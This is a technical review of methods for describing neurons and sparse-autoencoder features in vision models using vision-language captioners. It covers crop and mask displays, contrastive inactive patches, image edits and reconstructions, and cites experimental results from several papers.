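*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that enlarging the map ignores the receptive field, although ProtoPNet's code calculates it. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) makes much the same objection. Enlarging the map also assumes the network has kept everything in its original position. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as a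 reason for tracing the similarity back to the pixels instead, using a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

ProtoPNet's cut-off also hides how large the matching feature is, because it keeps a fixed share of each image. *Sanity checks and improvements* gives the cut-off as the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, while *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) gives it as the 90th. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, these keep the area of a square 50 or 71 pixels wide, about ten or twenty times the area of a 16-by-16-pixel beak.

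Enlarging the map can also move the patch. Some software has an option that places the centres of the outermost cells on the edge of the image instead of half a cell inside it. On a 7-by-7 map, this shifts a peak in an edge column outwards by 16 pixels, the full width of the small feature. The shift is zero in the middle of the image, so a few test images with central objects won't reveal it.

### Aircraft parts

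Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how a 7-by-7 map affects fine-grained labels. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the classifier's last feature map, and labelled features by hand from the 50 patches that activated each one most. No captioner was involved, so all the uncertainty in the labels comes from the patches and the person reading them.

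Sharma had cropped every photograph to the aircraft, which gives the small parts as many cells as possible. On a side view of an airliner 35 metres long, one cell still covers about five metres. A feature labelled "rear landing gear" was also active around the engine, and features for cabin windows were also active on the surrounding fuselage. Sharma takes this as a sign that the features react to more than one thing. That may be right, but a five-metre square around the landing gear of a Boeing 737 will often contain part of an engine too, so the patches alone can't show whether a feature reacts to both parts or only to one of them.

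A blurring test on eight of the features gives some idea of how far the evidence extended:

| Blurred area | Drop in feature activation | Images whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most active cell | 0.310 | 1.5% |
| Random cell | 0.033 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 cells around the most active cell | 1.578 | 22.0% |
| 3 × 3 cells around a random cell | 0.286 | 4.5% |

Blurring the active cell produced only a fifth of the drop that blurring the whole block did, so a captioner shown only that cell would probably miss much of what activated the feature. But the block covers up to 18% of the image, so when the feature is a wheel, the block can also include a lot of the surrounding aircraft.

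The contrast with the random blocks may be stronger than the table shows. If the active cell is away from the edge, 3-by-3 blocks centred on 8 of the 48 other cells also include it. Unless Sharma's code excludes those blocks, about one in six random blocks blurs the active cell too, which could account for much of the 0.286.

### Enlarging the crop

If a researcher cuts a 64-pixel square from a 224-pixel image, a captioner whose encoder accepts 448-pixel images will enlarge the square to seven times its original width. The new pixels are blends of the old ones, so the enlarged square contains no more detail than the original.

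Cropping the region gives it more of the captioner's capacity. If InternVL3 receives the whole image as one 448-pixel picture, the region falls on about 21 of its 256 tokens, whereas a separate crop of the region fills all 256.

Cutting the same region from the original file adds real detail. If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, the square cut from it is about 293 pixels wide and holds 21 times as many pixels. The captioner then magnifies it only one and a half times.

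To find the region in the original, the researcher has to undo whatever the software did to the photograph before the network received it. A common routine shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle. If s is the scale factor and o is the number of pixels cut from the left or top, a position x in the network's input corresponds to

x_original = (x + o) / s

For a photograph 1,536 pixels wide and 1,024 high, s is 0.25, and the routine cuts 80 pixels from the left and 16 from the top. A region from 0 to 64 across the network's input therefore runs from 320 to 576 in the original. Stretching 224 pixels to 1,536 without accounting for the central crop gives 0 to 439 instead, which misses more than half of the region. The calculation also limits how far padding can extend, because pixels outside the central square never reached the unit.

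### What small details cost a captioner

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured how much size affects the performance of vision-language models. They used questions about text in photographs, such as the name on a sign, and grouped them by the share of the image the answer occupied. Small answers took up less than 0.5% of the area, medium ones up to 5%, and large ones more than 5%. On a 224-pixel square image, 0.5% is a square just under 16 pixels wide.

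They then repeated the questions, adding an enlarged crop of the answer's location to the full image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the crop.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

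Without the crop, every model did worse on small text than on medium text. The models usually attended more to the right place even when they answered wrongly, so Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble perceiving the detail, not finding it.

The crops probably helped by showing the models where to look as well as by supplying detail. With them, BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o all did better on small text than on large text, which sharpness alone wouldn't explain. A tight crop around the answer excludes every other word in the photograph. This distorts the results less when the task is describing neurons, because the display is supposed to show the location.

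These are older models, and newer ones can take in much larger pictures. The V* benchmark (Penghao Wu and Saining Xie, 2024) has 191 multiple-choice questions about small things in high-resolution photographs. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 61.3% of them correctly when it receives the image as 576 tokens and 79.1% when it can use up to about 16,000. InternVL3-8B goes from 59.2% with a single 256-token tile to 70.7% with up to 12 tiles. If a captioner's image resolution can be changed, raising it may help as much as a better display.

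Crops can still help at full resolution. One cropping method, HiDe, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 79.1% to 91.6%, but the model scored only 78.0% with another, ViCrop. The choice of region matters a lot. In a separate experiment, adding a crop of the wrong part of the image raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A crop based on a misplaced activation map would also help little.

Wu and colleagues also tested why a crop helps. They cut the relevant region once from the original photograph and once from the shrunken copy the model had already received, enlarged both to the same size, and added one or the other to the full image. Across 32 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, the crop from the shrunken copy raised accuracy by a median of 9.0 points, typically 85% of the gain from the sharper crop. Even adding an unaltered copy of the region's tokens raised accuracy on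 V* by 1.0 to 4.7 points. They infer that a crop helps partly by giving the region a larger share of the model's attention.

So the seven-times enlargement may be more useful than its lack of detail suggests. LLaVA-1.5 was one of the two models tested, and in the standard set-up its crops from the shrunken copy could be as narrow as 84 pixels, not far from the 64 in the example. But when the target was extremely small, directing more attention to its tokens barely helped, because they no longer contained the detail.

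Cropping from the original also carries a risk that doesn't arise when crops are used to answer questions, because the captioner may receive details that were lost in the shrunken image given to the unit's model. It might read the lettering on a badge that was a grey smudge at 224 pixels and describe a unit that responds to badges as one that responds to that word. A researcher can use the sharp crop to identify the object and an enlarged crop of the shrunken image to check that the details in the caption were visible to the unit's model.

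### The Describe Anything Model

In *Describe Anything*, Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a captioner that takes both a crop, which keeps the detail, and the whole image, which keeps the surroundings. They had found the usual displays unsatisfactory for small objects, because masks and crops sometimes left too little information for a model to recognise the object, and outlines and other marks could blend into a busy scene.

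The *Describe Anything Model* (DAM) receives a *focal prompt*, made up of the full image, a close-up and a mask for each. The close-up is the rectangle around the region, enlarged to three times its width and height, with a minimum of 48 pixels in each direction. It is 48 pixels wide for a 16-pixel feature, but 192 pixels wide for the 64-pixel block, which could bring the whole bird back into view. However, DAM receives the mask as a separate input, so nothing has to be painted over the picture to show which part to describe.

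One encoder processes the full image and its mask. A second processes the close-up, and at each layer it can look up information from the first:

h′ = h + tanh(γ) · CrossAttn(h, z)

Here h is the current representation of the close-up, z is the representation of the full image, and CrossAttn is an attention step that adds information from the full image to each part of the close-up. γ starts at zero, so the full image has no effect on the close-up's representation at first, and training adjusts how much it contributes. The language model receives 196 tokens, no more than it would for a single image.

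Lian and colleagues scored the descriptions by having a language model answer 892 prepared questions about them. "Positive" questions test whether a description includes a correct detail of the region, and "negative" ones test whether it avoids details that are wrong or belong to something else.

| Input | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 32.1% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Tight crop | 43.5% | 76.6% | 60.1% |
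| Full image and tight crop, one after the other | 26.3% | 58.6% | 42.4% |
| Full image and tight crop, linked by attention | 45.7% | 80.6% | 63.2% |
| Close-up with surroundings | 47.3% | 83.6% | 65.4% |
| Full image and close-up, linked by attention | 52.3% | 82.2% | 67.3% |

Most of the benefit of context came from the area just around the region. Adding this area to the tight crop raised the average by 5.3 points, and then adding the full image raised it by another 1.9. The full image brought more correct details into the descriptions but also slightly lowered the negative score, which is consistent with a little of the scene leaking into them.

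Simply placing the full image and the crop one after the other gave the worst result, though it helped in the question-answering experiments. A question such as "What is the name on the sign?" specifies what to look for in both pictures. A request for a description doesn't, so it may have been unclear which picture the model should describe. Someone who gives a general captioner both versions of an exemplar should probably say that the crop is the subject and the full image is only for reference.

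DAM averaged 67.3% on this test, compared with 61.5% for GPT-4o and 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lian and colleagues tested DAM on people, objects and parts of objects, not neurons, and most of the masks followed the outlines of what they marked. An activation mask made of a few square cells would be an unfamiliar input. DAM might treat the squares as a rough sketch of the nearest object and describe the whole object, so it would need the test with false activation maps before anyone relied on it.

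*FineCaption* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the mask separate, but raises the resolution of the whole image instead of adding a close-up. One encoder takes the mask with a 336-pixel copy of the image, and two others take a 1,024-pixel copy. It avoids boxes because the masks in its data fill only 56% of the rectangles around them. FineCaption scored 128.0 on CIDEr, which measures overlap in wording with human-written captions. A model with a mask at 336 pixels scored 93.9, and one with a box at 1,024 pixels scored 95.1. The models also differ in other ways, so combining a mask with high resolution doesn't explain the whole gap. Because the mask itself enters at 336 pixels, a very small region could still be imprecise.

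### Naming what is distinctive about a part

A caption can name the right small part but omit its distinguishing details. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to describe the physical traits of insects and spiders. They trained an SAE on DINOv2's representations of about five million specimen photographs and kept features that appeared more often in a species than in its genus as a whole. They then drew a box around each feature's active region and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model, to describe the trait. This produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

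The boxes narrowed the descriptions. Given three unmarked photographs of the spider *Agyneta straminicola*, the captioner listed the shape, colour and texture of the head, thorax and abdomen, then described the legs. With boxes, it wrote only "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." For another spider, *Thymoites guanicae*, the captioner described the whole body when shown a heatmap of the areas a classifier had used, but described a leg when shown a box.

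The box captions for *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola* are identical. Pahuja and colleagues selected the features because they were unusually common in one species, yet "thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" would fit the legs of many spiders. The feature may respond to something subtler, such as the spacing of bands on the leg, that the captioner could not detect or left out. Or the feature may really be this general and just happen to be more frequent in the photographs of one species.

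Expert ratings can miss this problem. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions, and Pahuja and colleagues report that the descriptions were biologically plausible. But a generic description of a leg is plausible too. More encouragingly, training BioCLIP, a species-recognition model, on the descriptions improved its accuracy on photographs taken in the wild, so at least some of them must contain useful information.

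*From Activation to Intervention* gives a measure of how much gets lost in words. In its test with pairs of similar photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra received either a text description of the feature or the marked exemplars themselves. Guessing gets 50%. These are the results for features of DINOv3:

| Photographs | Text description | Marked exemplars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (many kinds of thing) | 74.1% | 74.7% | 0.6 |
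| NABirds (birds) | 62.8% | 66.3% | 3.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 5.3 |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 5.9 |

The lower scores for birds and cars don't prove that those descriptions are worse, because two similar bird photographs are harder to tell apart than two similar ImageNet photographs. The last column is more informative because it compares the descriptions and the marked exemplars on the same pairs. On ImageNet, the one-sentence descriptions were nearly as useful as the exemplars. On birds and cars, the exemplars gave GPT-5.6-Terra useful information that its own descriptions had left out.

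## When several properties share the same region

A display shows where a unit is active, but not which property of that region activates it. In a photograph of a tiger, the same patch of the animal's side is striped, orange and furry. A unit for stripes, a unit for orange and a unit for tiger fur could therefore have the same activation map, and any mask, crop, outline or heatmap made from that map would look the same for all three. A finer map would help only if it showed the edges of individual stripes.

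The other exemplars can settle the question if they vary enough. If they show a zebra, a barcode and a deckchair, stripes are the only thing they have in common. But the exemplars could all be tigers, which would leave the question open.

People have this difficulty too. In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants saw bird photographs divided into 16 cells, with an SAE feature's activation level printed on each cell. For a feature that was active on water, three participants found the right region but described the feature differently. One named the texture and waves, another thought it was about the colour, and the third wrote "background/water".

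### Similar patches where the feature is inactive

The easiest extra evidence to gather is a set of patches that look similar but don't activate the feature, much like FALCON's contrasting images. A researcher who has run a large collection through the model to find exemplars already has the activations needed to find these patches.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) uses such patches to describe the features of a system that looks for defects in manufactured goods. The system, PatchCore, stores an encoder's representations of patches from normal images and measures how far each new patch's representation is from the nearest stored one. De Santis and colleagues trained a separate SAE on these differences for each kind of product. Each SAE has 64 features, at most four of which are active on any patch. They had GPT-5.6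 Sol, a general vision-language model, name each feature and label it as an anomaly, a distractor (such as glare) or uncertain.

Their example prompt combines several of the usual displays, with five high-activation panels for each feature. Each panel contains the full photograph with a red box around the active patch, an activation map, and a close-up of the patch with some of its surroundings. All the maps for a feature share one scale, so a weak activation looks weak. The prompt includes instructions not to name colours that come from the map and to treat the box as an approximate guide.

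Five more panels show patches where the feature's activation is zero. To choose them, De Santis and colleagues average the representations z_i of the n high-activation patches:

z̄ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i

They take the zero-activation patches whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to z̄, using at most one per image. They ask the model what the first five regions have in common that the second five lack.

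For the tiger, the most similar inactive patches might show a plain ginger cat. Orange fur would then not be enough to activate the feature, but stripes, orange stripes and tiger fur would all remain possible. An inactive zebra patch would rule out stripes. If the feature does react to stripes, however, zebra patches will activate it and so can't appear among the inactive ones. Inactive patches therefore can't confirm that a feature reacts to a particular property.

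A zero can also be misleading, because the TopK step may have set a stripe feature to zero on a striped patch. Choosing patches where the feature's value was already low before this step would avoid the problem.

To test the labels, De Santis and colleagues set the distractor features to zero, amplified the anomaly features and ran the detector again. On 40 kinds of product, the average AUROC (here the chance that a defective item scores higher than a normal one) rose from 0.8724 to 0.8857. Doing the same to randomly chosen features lowered it to 0.8545. On three other products, photographed under changed conditions such as different lighting, using the labels raised the AUROC from 0.6069 to 0.6599.

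The labels clearly contain useful information, but better detection is weak evidence that the names are accurate, because a feature would count as an anomaly whether it was called "scratch" or "dent". When De Santis and colleagues compared three labelling models on ten products, pairs of models agreed on only 68% to 81% of the labels, yet detection improved with all three. They also varied the SAE, the detector and the encoder, but they never removed the inactive patches or any other part of the display, so we can't tell how much each part helped.

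*From Activation to Intervention* has more direct evidence that contrast improves descriptions. When GPT-5.6-Terra made its predictions from written descriptions of 200 bird features, it was least accurate (62.9%) with descriptions based on marked exemplars alone and most accurate (67.3%) with descriptions that also drew on photographs with low activation. The researchers chose these photographs for their low activation, not their similarity to the exemplars, but they were probably similar enough to be informative because every photograph in the collection shows a bird.

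### Changing one property at a time

Contrast depends on what the collection contains. If tigers are the only orange striped things in it, the researcher has to make the missing images. One way is to take an exemplar, change a single property of the active region, leave everything else alone and measure the activation again. Four images are enough for the tiger:

| Image | Unit for stripes | Unit for orange | Unit for orange stripes | Unit for tiger fur |
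|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | High | High | High | High |
| Orange changed to grey | High | Low | Low | High or somewhat lower |
| Stripes removed, fur still orange | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Fur replaced by orange and black striped cloth | High | High | High | Low |

Activations of 10, 9, 2 and 8 would point to stripes, and 10, 3, 2 and 9 would point to orange stripes. The cloth is needed because, on the first three images, a unit for tiger fur that also depends on colour would give the same results as a unit for orange stripes.

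The edits have to be precise. The grey should be as light as the orange it replaces, or the contrast with the black stripes will change as well. An image editor may leave faint stripes behind or alter the whole picture, so the researcher can check for both by subtracting one version from the other. Editing several exemplars would also help, as would making a change of similar size outside the region for comparison, as in the deletion test.

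Agents such as MAIA can run these experiments automatically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* gives its agent a similar tool for testing whole classifiers. The tool edits one aspect of an image and records the change in the classifier's confidence. *AnyBottle* describes a typical use of edited images as testing whether a feature follows colour or shape, but considers such tests too expensive for a whole SAE dictionary. It first selects the few dozen features that a classification task needs and has the agent name only those. It still recommends that a person check the names.

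Generated images can replace the exemplars altogether. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no display. A language model receives a list of concepts, each with the neuron's average activation on pictures of that concept, and proposes a new one. An image generator draws five pictures of the new concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to generalise from the three highest-scoring concepts. For one neuron, the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", with "physical exercise" as a broader description.

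This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because generated pictures also combine properties. A picture of a tiger will be striped, orange and furry, so "tiger" would score well for every unit in the table. A prompt such as "grey striped cloth" is much more informative.

Comparing generated pictures with random ones may not tell the descriptions apart either. For 100 ResNet-50 neurons, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.97 for their descriptions, out of a maximum of 1. But the average correlation between a neuron's activation on an image and how well the image matched the description was only 0.08. The three other methods they tested did no better, and the correlation is probably low partly because most images barely activate a given neuron. Still, pictures generated from a description can reliably activate a neuron more than random pictures do, even if the description doesn't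 predict the neuron's activation well. Zaigrajew and colleagues use average activation to choose between concepts because AUROC so often reaches its maximum.

They also check descriptions by using an image-to-image model to remove the named concept from an image, then measuring how far the activation falls. This is closer to the tiger test, although removing the whole tiger would remove its stripes and colour together.

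Ten starting concepts, ten rounds and the final generalisation require 105 pictures per unit, which comes to about 860,000 for an SAE with 8,192 features if no pictures are reused.

### Changing the feature and redrawing the image

Editing a photograph requires a guess about which property matters. *From Activation to Intervention* avoids the guess by changing the feature instead and converting the result back into a picture. The method, *Reconstructive SAE Intervention* (RecSAEI), replaces the encoder's token h_p at patch p with

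h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) a_p v

where a_p is the feature's activation at that patch and v is the SAE's vector for the feature. If the activation is 10, γ = 0 subtracts 10v and removes the feature, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 2 adds 10v. The method keeps the original token and adds only this difference, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't end up in the picture. It changes the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation, and never fewer than four.

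The changed tokens pass through the rest of the encoder and then a separately trained decoder, which turns them into an image. The captioner compares an image with the feature weakened to one with it strengthened. If weakening the feature turns the tiger grey but leaves its stripes, the feature probably represents orange. Steering on a blank image also needs no guess, but it produces a text description rather than a changed version of the exemplar.

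For one of the bird features, photographs with high and low activation suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose, how prominent it was, or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter in the reconstructions, suggesting that it represented colour.

The main test was the same prediction task with pairs of similar photographs, using 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset and five pairs per feature. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy with different evidence:

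| Photographs and encoder | Marked exemplars | With reconstructions | With low-activation photographs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
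| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Low-activation photographs helped more than reconstructions in every row, although they are much easier to obtain. Adding reconstructions raised accuracy by another 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars but made little difference on ImageNet.

Adding reconstructions did not improve the written descriptions. In the experiment with 200 bird features, descriptions based on exemplars and low-activation photographs gave 67.3% accuracy, and those also based on reconstructions gave 67.1%. When GPT-5.6-Terra used the pictures directly, adding reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The researchers suggest that a single concise sentence can't hold all the information. Allowing longer descriptions would be an easy way to test this.

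The redrawn pictures are not always reliable. When the researchers ran them through the encoder again, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which they changed indirectly through a combination of patch features. A large change inside the encoder doesn't guarantee a useful picture. Changing the patches directly and strongly along the gradient of a class-token feature raised that feature's activation by 342.5 inside the encoder. But after the image was redrawn and encoded again, the activation was 18.5 below its starting point.

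The decoder may introduce a bias of its own. It learned from natural images, where some properties nearly always occur together, so strengthening "orange" on an animal might also add stripes. Testing the feature on a plain orange wall would reveal this.

The results may not apply to background features, because the researchers excluded any feature with more than 20% of its activation outside the main object. A feature for the branch under a bird, for example, would probably have been excluded. The method also needs a decoder that matches the encoder, and the study used only two encoders.

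### How interpretable are the features?

These remedies depend on the feature representing something a person could name. SAEs are based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model's internal state is a sum of many nearly independent directions, each with a meaning people can understand. Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well this holds for vision models by training 27 SAEs across three encoders, three datasets and three SAE designs.

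Their measure was the autointerpretability score. LLaVA 1.5 captioned the texture, shapes and colours in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. A language model, Gemma, wrote a one-sentence explanation from the captions and activations, then predicted the activations for other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average for each SAE ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

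The explanations were better than chance, since shuffling the captions lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01. In the final layer of DINOv2, SAE features averaged 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the encoder's own units. Even so, Gemma's predictions were far from accurate for most features.

The display probably affects this verdict. Chiaburu and colleagues average activations over cells 56 pixels wide, each covering about 16 of DINOv2's patches. A feature active on a single patch, such as a bird's eye, would appear at about a sixteenth of its strength next to a caption about the whole head. They acknowledge that the grid size strongly affects the explanations and that a low score may not be entirely due to the feature. They chose 16 cells after several attempts but don't report scores for other grids. They suggest that newer vision-language models could work from the images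 directly, which would allow a comparison on the same features.

Some of the SAEs were unusually dense. The TopK design, which had the lowest scores, kept about 2,460 of its 12,288 features active on each patch, compared with 25 in the SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues studied. The sparsest design kept at most 100 active and generally scored best. Density can't fully explain the scores, because a third design kept about half its features active and still did better than TopK. But the TopK scores in particular may be a poor guide to how sparser SAEs would score.

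A high score doesn't establish which property a feature responds to. Gemma explained one feature as "green vegetation", and the explanation scored 0.76. But in the published examples, a cell of blue and white sky had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a patch of grass. Cells with feathers had an activation of 3. The feature may respond to the surroundings of birds, whatever their color, and "green vegetation" could still predict it well because many of those surroundings are green. Pictures of bare sky and of a leaf, with no bird in either, would help test this.

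The survey offers some support for the scores, but it covered only two features, branches and water. Gemma and the 16 participants whose answers counted tended to do well on the same images (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Participants looked at the photographs while Gemma read captions, so the survey can't separate the effect of the display from the difference between people and a language model.

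### A routine for checking a description

A researcher can check a description without a special decoder:

1. Caption the same exemplars under two displays, in separate conversations. A mask and a whole photograph darkened outside the region make a good pair, because one hides the surroundings and the other keeps them. Add a few similar inactive patches to both if they are available.
2. Treat a difference in meaning as a warning. "Bird" and "branch" name different places, so the deletion test can help to decide between them. "Orange" and "striped" name properties of the same place, and covering that place removes both. Agreement isn't proof, since both displays contain the same tiger, so it's worth writing down at least one rival description even when the captions match.
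3. Find or generate new images on which the rival descriptions predict different results. For "orange" and "striped", use plain orange objects and grey striped ones, with about ten of each and as much variety as possible. Record the unit's highest activation on each image, and compare it with its activations on the exemplars and on random images.
4. Keep the description that predicts the activations. If only images with both properties activate the unit, combine the two descriptions. If neither kind does, go back to the exemplars and look for another property they share.
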